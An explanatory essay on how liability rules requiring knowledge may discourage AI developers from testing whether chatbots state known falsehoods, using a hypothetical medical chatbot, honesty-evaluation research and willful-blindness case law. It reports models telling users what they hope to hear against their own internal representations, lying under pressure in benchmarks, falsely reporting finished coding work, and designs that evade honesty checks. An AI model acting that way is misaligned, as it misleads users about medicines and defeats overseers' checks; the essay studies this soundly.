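# Willful blindness and AI developers' incentives not to learn what their models believe

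## What is the worry about AI developers who choose not to know?

Many legal rules punish a false statement only if the person responsible for it knew it was false. Researchers can now test, imperfectly, whether a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, states things that it internally represents as false. Running such a test may give a company the knowledge that makes it liable. That possibility gives the company a reason not to test, since it can then truthfully say it didn't know. Under the doctrine of willful blindness, courts treat some deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but it is less clear how much of this problem the doctrine covers.

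In a hypothetical case, a company sells a subscription chatbot that answers users' questions about symptoms, doses and drugs. The company trained the model partly on users' ratings, and users tend to rate agreeable answers highly. An engineer suspects that the chatbot sometimes tells people what they hope to hear when the model internally represents something else as true. A proper test would take a few weeks. The managers must decide whether to run it, and their lawyer has warned them that a bad result could come up in court.

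Some research supports the engineer's suspicion. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five language models for comparisons that make no sense, such as why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen. The team had already shown that these models could match brand names to generic names almost perfectly. Three OpenAI models complied for all 50 drugs, and the most resistant model, Llama3-70B, refused only 21 times. These models are now old, so the rates are out of date, but the effect of further training is more instructive. After training on 300 examples of such requests with clear refusals, GPT-4o-mini refused all 100 similar requests about cancer drugs, up from 12, but it complied with only 15 of 20 sensible requests.

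If the company does not look for harm caused by its model, perhaps nobody else will. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI guidance causes harm, no record of it exists outside the platform, users have no way to report it, and independent researchers cannot measure the consequences.

### Truth, honesty and belief

The engineer suspects something narrower than that the chatbot gets things wrong. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, supply the vocabulary. An AI system is truthful if its statements match the world, and honest if its statements match its own beliefs. They call a system "undeluded" if its beliefs match the world. For every statement S:

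- truthful: states(S) ⇒ true(S)
- honest: states(S) ⇒ believes(S)
- undeluded: believes(S) ⇒ true(S)

A chatbot that says something false is dishonest, mistaken, or both, and the false sentence alone does not show which. Suppose the chatbot tells a user that acetaminophen is gentler on the liver than Tylenol, which is the same drug. If the model has mislearned the names and represents them as two drugs, the chatbot is honest but mistaken. If it represents them as one drug and says otherwise because the user seemed to want a reason to switch, the sentence is a known falsehood, meaning a statement that the model asserts while internally representing it as false. The user reads the same words in either case, and may take the two pills together and double the dose.

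Evans and colleagues define "lie" differently, as a false statement that has been strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure toward making it true. They leave belief out of the definition because they think it is unclear how to ascribe beliefs to most AI systems of the time.

A company cannot tell from an ordinary accuracy test whether its model's false answers are honest mistakes or known falsehoods. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reported a test in which a fifth of the answers from five chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, were "highly problematic". All of those answers could have been honest mistakes. An honesty evaluation tests for known falsehoods separately. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, put a model in a situation that rewarded misstating a fact, then asked it about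 the same fact several times without that pressure. They counted a lie when the answer under pressure contradicted the neutral ones. In their comparison of 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but, if anything, less honest.

Both the suspicion and the test presuppose that a model has beliefs. A model's belief here means what it internally represents as true, as inferred from its behavior across contexts or from its internal activity. Some writers reject the idea outright. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that AI systems can neither lie nor con, because lying requires knowing the truth and language models only carry out formal processes on text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think such arguments are mistaken because a system's goal does not determine how the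 system reaches it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, and humans came to track the truth, at least in some domains, as a byproduct. A model trained to predict text might likewise track truth because doing so helps it predict.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that carrying information is not the same as believing it, since an encyclopedia carries information but believes nothing. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) suggests that a representation seems too unstable to count as a belief if it does not steadily guide behavior from one prompt to the next. Herrmann and Levinstein turn worries like these into four conditions that a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree. It should be accurate, it should cohere with the model's other representations, it should work uniformly across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output.

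There is now decent evidence on stability, at least. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three domains, one of which was deciding whether a patient should have a test for chronic kidney disease. They asked 16 differently worded questions about each case, some calling for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then checked whether a single number per case, read as the model's degree of belief, could predict its answers to held-back questions. For the most capable models, this number ranked answers correctly roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. The study covers only yes-or-no unknowns and offers little evidence about what a model does under pressure to mislead, but it suggests that "the model believes this patient is probably ill" is a useful description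 and more than a figure of speech.

Researchers who build lie detectors have settled for working criteria to decide what a model believes. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which uses the term "knowing falsehoods", counts a model as believing something if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model says it once the incentive to say the opposite is gone, or if the model could not have done well in training without learning it. The paper also shows that two models can give the same denial when only one of them is lying. Reading the transcript can't distinguish them, so somebody has to examine the models.

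The philosophical dispute may matter less to the chatbot company. Suppose the test shows that the chatbot treats acetaminophen and Tylenol as the same drug whenever someone asks neutrally, but as different drugs whenever the user seems to want that answer. Even if a sceptic declines to call this lying, the managers would know that their product gives false drug advice on a point it gets right when asked neutrally. An injured user's lawyer could present that to a jury without claiming that the chatbot has beliefs.

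### What the model believes and what the company knows

A model may know that a statement is false when the company that developed it does not. The chatbot could state known falsehoods for a year without any employee being aware of it. Conversely, the company's doctors may have flagged an answer as wrong while the model still represents it as true. A knowledge-based rule imposes liability only if the developer knew of the falsehood or fault, so it depends on what the people at the company knew. The gap is smaller with a human salesperson, because a salesperson who lies knows it, and the law often attributes employees' knowledge to their employer. No settled rule attributes a model's internal states to its developer.

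So the outcome depends on how much awareness a rule requires. The *Model Penal Code*, an American template for criminal statutes, defines knowledge, recklessness and negligence in descending order and allows for "absolute" liability where a statute plainly intends it. Willful blindness ranks just below actual knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that willful blindness surpasses both recklessness and negligence, and that a willfully blind defendant "can almost be said to have actually known the critical facts" (quoted in Rantanen, 2011). For the chatbot company, the full range of levels looks like this.

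| Level of fault | What it takes | How the company fares |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Real awareness of the fact | Safe if it never tested and nobody knew; exposed if it found known falsehoods and kept selling |
| Willful blindness | Deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact one believes is highly probable | Exposed only if the managers already thought the problem very likely and steered away from the test |
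| Recklessness | Consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Exposed if the engineer's warning made such a risk plain and the managers carried on regardless |
| Negligence | Failing to take reasonable care, whether or not one was aware of the risk | Exposed if a reasonable developer would have run the test |
| Strict liability | Causing the harm, regardless of knowledge or care | Exposed once the advice injures someone, tested or not |

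The table simplifies the law. The code's version of negligence requires a gross deviation from reasonable care because it concerns crimes, and a user suing for damages would normally have less to prove. Some rules also count constructive knowledge, which the law attributes to someone who should have found out, and this makes them closer to negligence than their name suggests.

Near the top of the scale of culpability, ignorance is close to a complete defense, because under the code a mistake about a fact is a defense whenever it rules out the knowledge that the offense requires. Ignorance protects a defendant less with each step down, and at the bottom it doesn't protect them at all.

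The code also provides that proof of a higher level of fault satisfies any lower one, so someone who acted knowingly also meets a requirement of recklessness or negligence. A company that runs the test, gets a bad result and changes nothing has therefore met all three requirements. If it had never run the test, its opponents would have to argue about what its managers suspected or what a reasonable developer would have done.

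### How research can turn an innocent error into a knowing one

Three activities could move the chatbot company up the ladder. The most direct is an honesty evaluation, which tests whether the model's statements match its beliefs. The company might ask a few hundred drug questions neutrally, ask them again as users who obviously hope for a particular answer, and compare the answers.

Interpretability researchers infer what a model represents from its internal activity. They often use a probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity to detect a property such as whether the model takes a sentence to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing for beliefs to judging from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim. A probe could suggest that the chatbot represents its advice as false even when the wording of its answers shows no sign of this.

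Internal documentation is the least technical of the three and may matter the most in court. It includes the emails, bug reports and risk memos in which employees write down what they have found or what they fear. These documents make it possible to prove what a company knew, and they inform managers who might otherwise have stayed ignorant. *The 6D effect*, a post addressed to people working on advanced AI, argues that written warnings, especially from employees, make it much easier to hold a company liable when something goes wrong, and that companies tend to keep talk of risk out of documents for this reason. The same post argues that a single email can push a company into being much more careful. It is an informal account of how litigation works and presents no measurements. A written warning makes it riskier for managers to do nothing, but they may respond either by running the test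 or by asking the engineer not to put such concerns in writing again.

In its strongest form, the worry is that a company can worsen its legal position by doing the responsible thing and testing its model. Suppose a chatbot gives a user bad drug advice, and nobody at the company knows about the mistake until an evaluation reveals it. If the chatbot then gives another user the same advice, the company is selling a product it knows to be misleading, even though the model hasn't changed and the second user is no worse off than the first.

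The problem would disappear if repairs were instant, free and complete, but they rarely are. Chen and colleagues eliminated nearly all the false drug comparisons they tested for, but the repaired model refused some legitimate requests. While a company works on a repair, its chatbot may also keep answering questions from many subscribers. How much this discourages testing depends on the odds of finding a fault, the cost of fixing it and the size of the penalty, and a simple numerical model can make this precise. A company also has reasons to test besides legal ones, such as keeping its customers unharmed and loyal.

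Legal scholars take the worry seriously, even under liability rules that don't require knowledge. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for suing the developers of large AI models, but concedes that the prospect of such suits can be expected to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Ramakrishnan finds this especially disturbing because society depends so heavily on those same developers to discover the risks. Moving the chatbot company from a knowledge-based rule to a negligence rule would therefore weaken its incentive to stay ignorant but might not end it, since a written finding makes it much harder to claim later that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

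A developer can also avoid knowledge before there is any test to refuse. Evans and colleagues noted in 2021 that a developer who wanted a system that could lie without being labeled "dishonest" could make it minimally interpretable, perhaps so that the notion of belief makes little sense for it. The developer could also train the system to believe the convenient falsehood, so that it passes every honesty check while misleading its users. Partly for this reason, Evans and colleagues preferred a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that an AI system could feasibly have recognized as too likely to be false. They were concerned with rules that depend on what the model believes, but a minimally interpretable design works just as well against rules that depend on what the developer knows. If the chatbot company picks a design that nobody can interpret, its managers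 will never have to decide whether to examine what the model believes.

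## Why can liability for knowing falsehood discourage testing?

Suppose the managers of the chatbot company estimate a 30% chance that the chatbot has the fault the engineer suspects. A test costs $1 million. A fix costs $15 million, which covers retraining and lost revenue from customers who leave because the repaired chatbot refuses some sensible questions. If the fault exists and nobody fixes it, users suffer $40 million of harm. These figures are hypothetical, and for simplicity the test always finds the fault and the fix always removes it.

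Testing, and fixing the fault if there is one, costs the company 1 + 0.3 × 15 = $5.5 million on average. Not testing costs society 0.3 × 40 = $12 million on average, so the test is worth running. The company could apply the fix without testing, but that would cost $15 million, which is more than the $12 million in harm it could expect to prevent.

Under a pure knowledge-based rule, the company will fix the fault if a test finds it, because $15 million is less than the $40 million it would owe for leaving the fault alone. Testing therefore costs the company $5.5 million on average. Not testing costs it nothing, since it never learns of the fault, so a company that cares only about money will not test. Larger penalties don't change this, because a company that never tested would owe nothing even if courts tripled the damages for known falsehoods.

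Under strict liability, by contrast, not testing costs the company $12 million on average, so it runs the test. It would pay up to 0.3 × ($40 million − $15 million) = $7.5 million for the test, which is also the test's value to society.

Negligence leads to the same result if courts treat testing as part of reasonable care. A company that skips the test then owes $40 million if the fault exists, while one that tests and fixes the fault owes nothing. But if courts ask only whether the company dealt sensibly with the faults it knew about, as they might, negligence works like a knowledge-based rule, and the company again owes nothing if it stays ignorant.

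### When victims can't prove the harm

Strict liability gives the company a reason to test only if injured users can win their cases. A user who took a double dose of acetaminophen on the chatbot's advice would have to connect a liver injury to a conversation from some time ago, still have a copy of it, and persuade a court that the advice caused the injury. Most people probably wouldn't manage all three.

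Let *q* be the chance that the company ends up paying for an unfixed fault. If it doesn't test, it then pays $12*q* million on average, while testing still costs $5.5 million. The company tests only if *q* is above 5.5/12, or about 0.46. An evaluation that caught only four faults in five would raise this threshold to 0.48.

For any set of figures, with no other costs to a bad result, testing pays when

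*q* > (cost of test) / (chance of fault × harm) + (cost of fix) / (harm)

In the chatbot case the test contributes 1/12, or 0.08, and the fix contributes 15/40, or 0.375, so the price of the fix matters much more than the price of the test. Even if honesty evaluations were free, the company wouldn't run one if its chance of paying were below 0.375, because it wouldn't fix a fault it knew about. Between 0.375 and 0.46, the company would fix a fault that somebody pointed out but wouldn't test for one itself.

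The same arithmetic applies to a rule that treats willful blindness as knowledge. If the company doesn't test, it pays only when a court finds that it deliberately avoided the truth, so it will test only if it thinks the chance of that finding is above 0.46. A larger penalty can make up for a smaller chance. If courts applied the doctrine to one faulty, untested chatbot in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $183 million, more than four and a half times the harm. Victims may also have to prove both the harm and the blindness. If they had a 0.7 chance of proving the harm and a 0.6 chance of then proving the blindness, the company would pay only 42 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.6). That is below the 0.46 threshold, so it would not test.

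Read literally, the willful blindness doctrine wouldn't cover these managers, because it requires a belief that the fault is highly probable and they put the chance at only 0.3. Yet the test would save society $6.5 million on average.

### What a bad result reveals about the past

The analysis so far covers only the test's effect on the company's future liability. But the chatbot has been answering questions for some time, and it may already have harmed a few users who don't suspect it was the cause. Call the damages the company would owe them *R*. Suppose that these users would sue if the test were positive, perhaps because their lawyers obtained the result, and that otherwise they never would.

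Testing now costs the company 1 + 0.3 × (15 + *R*) million dollars on average, or 5.5 + 0.3*R*. Even under strict liability, with certain proof of any future harm, testing saves the company money only if that figure is below 12, which means *R* must be below about $21.7 million. The limit is lower when proof of future harm is less certain.

| Chance of paying for future harm from an unfixed fault | Average cost of not testing | Largest past liability at which testing still pays |
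|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | $12.0 million | $21.7 million |
| 0.8 | $9.6 million | $13.7 million |
| 0.6 | $7.2 million | $5.7 million |
| 0.4 | $4.8 million | None: the company doesn't test even if *R* is zero |

It is a bit artificial to assume that victims can easily prove future harm but can never prove past harm without the company's test. If they could prove past harm just as well without the test, the company would owe *R* either way and could ignore it when deciding whether to test. Liability for past harm discourages testing to the extent that the test gives victims their evidence. This is one way to explain Ramakrishnan's concern that even negligence suits could discourage developers from investigating.

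Past liability is no reason for society to want less testing. The damages move money from the company to the people it has injured, and the test still prevents just as much future harm. But the company's past liability, *R*, grows with time. If a faulty chatbot has done harm at a rate of $40 million a year since launch, *R* passes $21.7 million after about six and a half months. The longer a company puts off testing, the more reason it has to keep putting it off. Before launch *R* is zero, so a company worried about past liability should find it much easier to test then.

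### Liability and the incentive to learn about risk

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, showed that strict liability leads potential injurers to learn about a risk whenever doing so is worthwhile for society, and then to take the right amount of care. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) explain in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* that this result assumes potential injurers have no insurance and are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average costs. Under negligence, Shavell's results depended on whether liability was based only on how much care the injurer took or also on whether they had learned about the risk.

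A negligence rule can even cause too much investigation. Kaplow and Shavell argued in 1992 that this happens because anyone who meets the standard of care escapes liability even for the harm they still cause. In the chatbot case, suppose that the fix removed only half of the harm and that the test cost $5 million. Testing and fixing would then cost society 5 + 0.3 × (15 + 20) = $15.5 million, which is more than the $12 million of harm without a test. But if courts excused every company that fixed its fault and held every other company liable, the company would still run the test, because testing would cost it only 5 + 0.3 × 15 = $9.5 million and save it $12 million in liability.

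Insurance, by contrast, can discourage injurers from learning about a danger. Bajtelsmit and Thistle studied injurers who dislike risk and can buy liability insurance at a fair price. Learning about the danger helps them choose the right precautions, but they risk discovering that they are in the high-cost group. People who stay ignorant can insure against that risk. Under both strict liability and negligence, this advantage of ignorance can outweigh the benefit of better precautions, so injurers may prefer not to know even when the information is free.

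This could happen to the chatbot company if the fix cost $35 million. Testing would still be slightly cheaper on average than full insurance under strict liability, at $11.5 million against a premium of $12 million. But the company would swap a predictable premium for a 30 percent chance of a $36 million bill, so cautious managers might well pay the premium and skip the test. Bajtelsmit and Thistle acknowledge that insurers can partly offset this incentive by charging customers with a history of claims more at renewal.

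### Duties to disclose test results

A company may also have to publish what it finds. Publication can help users protect themselves from dangers they would not otherwise have heard about, but it also means that a bad result costs the company sales. These lost sales play the same role as *R* in the calculation above.

Matthews and Postlewaite showed in 1985 that sellers may gather less information if they have to disclose it. In their review *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to report all the findings. They describe the result as applying to information that is costly to acquire, whereas Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, say the 1985 analysis assumes that acquiring information costs nothing. If Polinsky and Shavell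 are right, the effect is stronger than the drug example suggests, because sellers would turn down even free information.

Polinsky and Shavell's own analysis explains where the incentive comes from. Each firm sells a different product and doesn't know how much harm, *h*, it will cause. The firm can pay to find out. Customers know how harmful such products are in general, but they can't see whether a particular firm has investigated. Let π(*h*) be the firm's profit when customers expect harm *h*, which falls as *h* rises, and let *s* be the harm that customers expect from a firm that says nothing. With no liability for harm, information is worth the following to the firm:

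- if the firm must disclose: E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*])
- if disclosure is voluntary: E[max(π(*h*) − π(*s*), 0)]

E is the average over the possible levels of harm. The voluntary case uses a maximum because the firm can publish good news and withhold bad news.

Suppose the chatbot company's product has a 70% chance of being sound. Leaving aside repairs and lawsuits, the company earns $30 million if customers know the product is sound and $5 million if they know it is faulty. If the company must disclose any test result, customers can infer from its silence that it hasn't tested, and it earns $20 million. With a test, it earns 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 5 = $22.5 million on average, so testing is worth $2.5 million. If disclosure is voluntary, customers will suspect a silent company of hiding something, and it earns only $18 million by staying silent. But a company that tests can keep quiet about a bad result,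 so it earns 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 18 = $26.4 million on average, and testing is worth $8.4 million. The company would therefore pay for a $5 million test if disclosure were voluntary, but not if it were compulsory.

Polinsky and Shavell prove that testing is always more valuable to a firm under voluntary disclosure than under mandatory disclosure. But they find that either rule can be better overall, because customers make worse choices when firms hide bad results. The same holds under negligence, assuming firms meet the standard of care and so never pay damages. Under strict liability the two rules are equivalent, because customers who know they will receive full compensation don't care how risky a product is.

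That last result probably won't carry over to chatbots, because users who can barely trace their injuries to the chatbot can't count on full compensation, and money is poor compensation for a damaged liver. A more important simplification is that, in the analysis of negligence and strict liability, firms choose their precautions before they learn how much harm the product will do. They therefore can't use the information to repair the product, which is the main reason to test a chatbot. The possibility of repair arguably strengthens the case for letting companies keep results private, because a company that finds a fault privately may also fix it, although the users it has already harmed would never hear about it.

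Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found by contrast that voluntary disclosure gives people too much reason to acquire information, and that sellers should have to disclose what they learn. Some information is mere foreknowledge, which helps its holder get a better deal without making the product more valuable. A seller may therefore spend a lot to discover good news it can advertise, even though society gains little from it. But a knowledge-based rule leads to too little testing when a company refuses a $1 million test with an average benefit to society of $7.5 million.

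Polinsky and Shavell point out that if a government could order exactly the right tests, it could demand the results without discouraging testing. Regulators rarely know enough to order the right tests. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke.

### Companies that police their own employees

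A similar problem arises when a company is liable for its employees' crimes. The classic treatment is Arlen (1994), *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*. Monitoring saves the company money because employees who expect to be caught commit fewer crimes. But it also uncovers some of the crimes they still commit, and the company pays for those.

The second effect can easily be larger. Suppose a company's salespeople commit ten frauds a year, and the authorities discover one and fine the company $5 million. The company then sets up a compliance team. The number of frauds falls by 40 percent, to six, but half of these now come to light, so the fines triple to $15 million. With half of all frauds still coming to light, the team would have to cut the number below two to save the company any money, even if its members worked for free. Doubling the fine for each fraud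 would double the $10 million increase, so a harsher law would make the company less willing to set up the team.

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, distinguish between preventive measures, which make misconduct harder or less rewarding, and policing measures, which make wrongdoers more likely to be punished. Strict liability encourages prevention more reliably than it encourages policing, so they favor high penalties with a reduction for companies that police themselves. Honesty evaluations are closer to policing, since they produce evidence of the fault. A company that fears such evidence may prefer to retrain its chatbot in a general way and hope that this fixes the problem, because doing so leaves no record of what was wrong.

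The comparison with employees is imperfect, and it is unclear whether the differences make testing a chatbot more or less worthwhile than monitoring employees. Salespeople may behave better simply because they know about the compliance team, whereas testing a chatbot doesn't improve it until somebody pays for the fix. But a good fix stops the fault from recurring in every conversation at once, which no compliance team can do with a sales force.

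### Who pays for hallucinations

All of this assumes that the developer would be liable for the harm. When a professional uses the chatbot, the law could instead hold the professional liable. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares the two arrangements. In its model, an expert such as a physician consults an AI system before choosing between a safe step and a risky one, such as an established drug and surgery. The system sometimes hallucinates, producing a plausible answer from faulty information. The expert can pay to check the answer, but a check catches only some hallucinations. The developer can spend money to make the system more accurate, but the expert cannot see how much the developer spends.

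If the expert is liable, the expert checks exactly as often as is best for society. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because it doesn't pay for the harm and can't charge for an improvement buyers can't see. If the developer is liable, it may invest in accuracy, but the expert may check too little, since someone else will pay for a mistake. In some cases the expert instead checks too much, because being shielded from liability makes them willing to use a system they should have ignored.

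Checking also weakens the developer's incentive to prevent hallucinations. In the model, when an expert catches 60 percent of hallucinations, the developer gains 60 percent less from preventing one more. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that experts should bear the liability only when making them check is critical, and that developers should bear it once the technology is accurate enough to use without checks.

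In De Chiara and colleagues' model, the expert does the monitoring and the developer always knows how accurate its system is, so the model doesn't cover deliberate ignorance. Still, a developer that can avoid liability by not testing is in much the same position as one that the law exempts. Other people bear the harm, and the developer has no legal reason to reduce it. Putting liability on users makes some sense when they are physicians, who can check an answer against other sources, but much less when they are the chatbot company's subscribers, who ask about their symptoms because they don't know the answer.

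### When the incentive weakens

Developers often need to know about a fault for business reasons. Even under a knowledge-based rule, the chatbot company will test if fixing the fault would bring in more than $5.5 million / 0.3 = $18.3 million of extra profit. Fixing a fault that annoys customers could plausibly bring in that much. If a coding assistant falsely reports that it has finished a job, programmers will notice and may switch to a rival, so its developer has a commercial reason to investigate. The medical chatbot's fault pleases users, so fixing it might lose customers. In that case, the commercial incentive would discourage testing, as the legal one does.

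Ignorance is also less attractive if somebody else will find the fault, but the effect is smaller than one might expect and comes mainly from companies' fear of embarrassment. If outside researchers were certain to find the fault and tell the company before users came to harm, the company would have to pay for the fix, at an average cost of 0.3 × 15 = $4.5 million. This is still cheaper than testing, because the researchers have done the company's testing for it. The company would test only if public exposure cost it at least another $3.3 million in lost business. If the researchers found the fault only 60 percent of the time, and the company otherwise paid nothing, exposure would have to cost at least $15.6 million.

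Competitors have a stronger motive to test than researchers do. *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2015) describes how companies test rivals' products in the hope of getting them blocked from sale. It finds that tests by the regulator can crowd out tests by competitors, and that regulators can rely on competitors' tests in industries with a moderate number of competitors that have strong brands and high quality. The leading AI developers seem to fit this description fairly well. But rivals can usually only question each other's chatbots. They don't have the access to a model's internal activity that a probe requires, so they are likely to miss known falsehoods that questioning doesn't reveal.

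Customers can insist on tests before they buy. A hospital might refuse to license the chatbot without an honesty evaluation, and a contract worth more than $5.5 million in profit would change the managers' minds. In theory, ordinary customers could have the same effect by assuming the worst about any company that publishes no results. The company with the best product would publish to set itself apart, then the next best would do so, until only the worst stayed silent. Dranove and Jin explain that this often fails in practice because buyers may not pay attention, may not understand the results, or may be too trusting. Hospital patients, for instance, may stubbornly believe that their own providers are above average, and subscribers to a medical chatbot seem unlikely to do better. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, companies with bad results can also hide among companies that never tested.

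Some developers promise to cover their customers' losses. De Chiara and colleagues mention Microsoft's pledge to protect paying customers sued for copyright infringement over its AI software's output, and suggest that such a promise can commit the company to investing more in avoiding infringement. A developer that made a similar promise about false medical advice would be choosing something like strict liability, so it would have good reason to test.

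Insurers could demand an honesty evaluation before covering a chatbot, but they will care about the result only if they might have to pay claims over an untested product. Under a pure knowledge-based rule, a company that never tests owes its users no damages, so it doesn't need liability insurance and no insurer has a reason to ask for a test.

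## When does the law treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge?

Few American courts apply a knowledge-based rule as strictly as the calculations above assume, because the doctrine of willful blindness lets them treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. They developed the doctrine mostly in criminal cases, where the defendant had often stopped investigating just before becoming certain. A company that declines to test its model may have stopped much earlier, so the doctrine's exact requirements matter.

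### The driver who left the compartment alone

The best-known early American case is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A stranger in a Tijuana bar offered to sell marijuana to Jewell and a friend. When they declined, he offered them $100 to drive a car across the border. The friend refused because it "didn't sound right", but Jewell accepted. He looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, where he noticed an odd empty space but didn't investigate it. The car had 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the rear seat. According to a federal agent, Jewell said he had thought there was probably something illegal in the car, but since he hadn't found it, he assumed the border officers wouldn't either.

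The law punished only people who imported or possessed drugs "knowingly", and Jewell testified that he hadn't known about the drugs. The trial judge told the jury to convict him anyway if his ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. The jury convicted, and nine of the thirteen appeal judges upheld the verdict. They reasoned that people ordinarily say they "know" things they aren't certain of, and that drug traffickers would exploit a defense of deliberate ignorance. They also made the more contested claim that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge.

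Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, objected on behalf of the four dissenters that the jury could have convicted Jewell without finding that he thought he was probably carrying drugs. He gave the example of a child on vacation in Mexico whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package. The child may firmly intend to take it home without learning what is inside, but he is innocent unless he is aware that it very probably contains drugs. Avoiding information is therefore not enough to make someone guilty. A software company, for example, skips many possible tests every week, usually for ordinary reasons.

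Kennedy preferred section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, under which a person knows a fact if they are "aware of a high probability of its existence", unless they actually believe that it does not exist. The majority agreed that the jury should have heard both conditions but thought the judge's instruction implied them.

Under the code's rule, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, even if they did nothing to avoid confirming it. The drafters' commentary limits the rule to existing facts and excludes the future results of a person's conduct. In the chatbot company's case, the existing fact is that the chatbot misstates what the model represents about acetaminophen, and a user's liver injury is a future result. A strong enough warning could therefore establish that the managers knew about the fault without establishing that they knew it would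 hurt anyone.

Under the exception for sincere belief, a manager who is convinced that the chatbot is honest doesn't count as knowing about the fault, however poor the grounds. The rule also leaves out people who haven't made up their minds. Rollin Perkins, a criminal law scholar whom both sides in *Jewell* cited, complained that the code doesn't cover the buyer of stolen goods "who has no belief one way or the other" but has received a warning and shuts his eyes. This is roughly the position of the chatbot company's managers, who put the chance of a fault at 30%.

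### The landlord who never drove past his house

Prosecutors who rely on willful blindness often ask the judge for an "ostrich instruction", which lets jurors infer knowledge from a strong suspicion and a refusal to look. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Giovanetti* (1990) limits when judges may give it. In 1982 Nicholas Janis, a gambler, rented a house he partly owned to a bookmaker he knew, supposedly for a friend who had just divorced. A gambling ring took bets there by telephone for months, and an aide to the ring's head often paid the rent. The house was just off Janis's route to work, and the government argued that he could easily have driven by to see what was going on.

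The appeals court held that the instruction was a mistake. Judge Richard Posner pointed out that ostriches, at least in popular belief, "are not merely careless birds", since they bury their heads in order not to see. Janis had shown no curiosity, but he had done nothing to avoid learning the truth. If the house had stood on his usual route and he had taken a detour to avoid seeing it, the instruction would have been proper. Without a requirement of deliberate avoidance, Posner warned, jurors might convict people of knowing crimes when they had only been negligent.

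Posner did allow for purely mental avoidance, which he described as "a cutting off of one's normal curiosity by an effort of will". Jurors have to infer an effort of will because they can't observe it, and this makes the requirement easier to satisfy. In a later case in the same court, summarized in the Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Tantchev* (2019), a shipper had exported containers of stolen cars that his customers had packed, and he said he had never looked inside. The court upheld the ostrich instruction, partly because he had years of experience in shipping and had cut off his normal curiosity by never looking.

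It is hard to see why a shipper who never opens a container is avoiding knowledge when a landlord who never drives past his rental house is not. The best explanation may be that the shipper has more reason to look in the container than the landlord has to spy on his tenant. If so, once most AI developers routinely run honesty evaluations, the law could treat a developer that never runs them more like the shipper than the landlord.

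### The manufacturer who misled its own lawyer

*Global-Tech* extended the doctrine to civil patent suits and gave it a standard form. SEB, a French company, had invented a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, wanted to make a fryer for an American company. It bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong that had no U.S. patent markings and copied everything except the cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, but didn't mention the copying. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote a letter reporting no infringement. When SEB sued Pentalpha, Pentalpha argued that it hadn't known about the patent until SEB sued the American company.

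The law in question required knowledge. The Supreme Court's opinion, which WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes in full, allows willful blindness to substitute for knowledge on two conditions:

- The defendant must personally have believed that the fact was highly probable.
- The defendant must have acted deliberately to avoid finding out.

The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The justices thought this test too loose, because a known risk may be far from highly probable and a person can be indifferent without trying to avoid the truth.

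Pentalpha lost even under the stricter test. Its president, John Sham, was a named inventor on many U.S. patents and knew that products made for foreign markets usually lack U.S. markings. The justices could think of no motive for withholding information from the lawyer except to be able to claim plausible deniability later. They had no direct evidence of what Sham was thinking, but inferred that he deliberately avoided learning the truth because no innocent explanation fit what he did.

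An AI company could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it hires outside evaluators to check its chatbot's honesty but doesn't tell them which questions worried its engineer. A favorable report would offer little protection in court, and might hurt the company by suggesting that the managers knew which questions to avoid.

Kennedy, the only dissenter, wrote 35 years after *Jewell* that "Willful blindness is not knowledge", and that judges shouldn't extend a statute to a different state of mind by analogy. He noted that a person can think infringement highly probable and still conclude that there is none. The Model Penal Code explicitly protects such a person, but the Court's two conditions don't. Kennedy also thought the doctrine unnecessary, because a jury could infer from the same facts that Pentalpha actually knew. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent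 Infringement* (2011) describes the decision as the Court's first holding that willful blindness can replace actual knowledge, with possible consequences for every federal crime that requires such knowledge.

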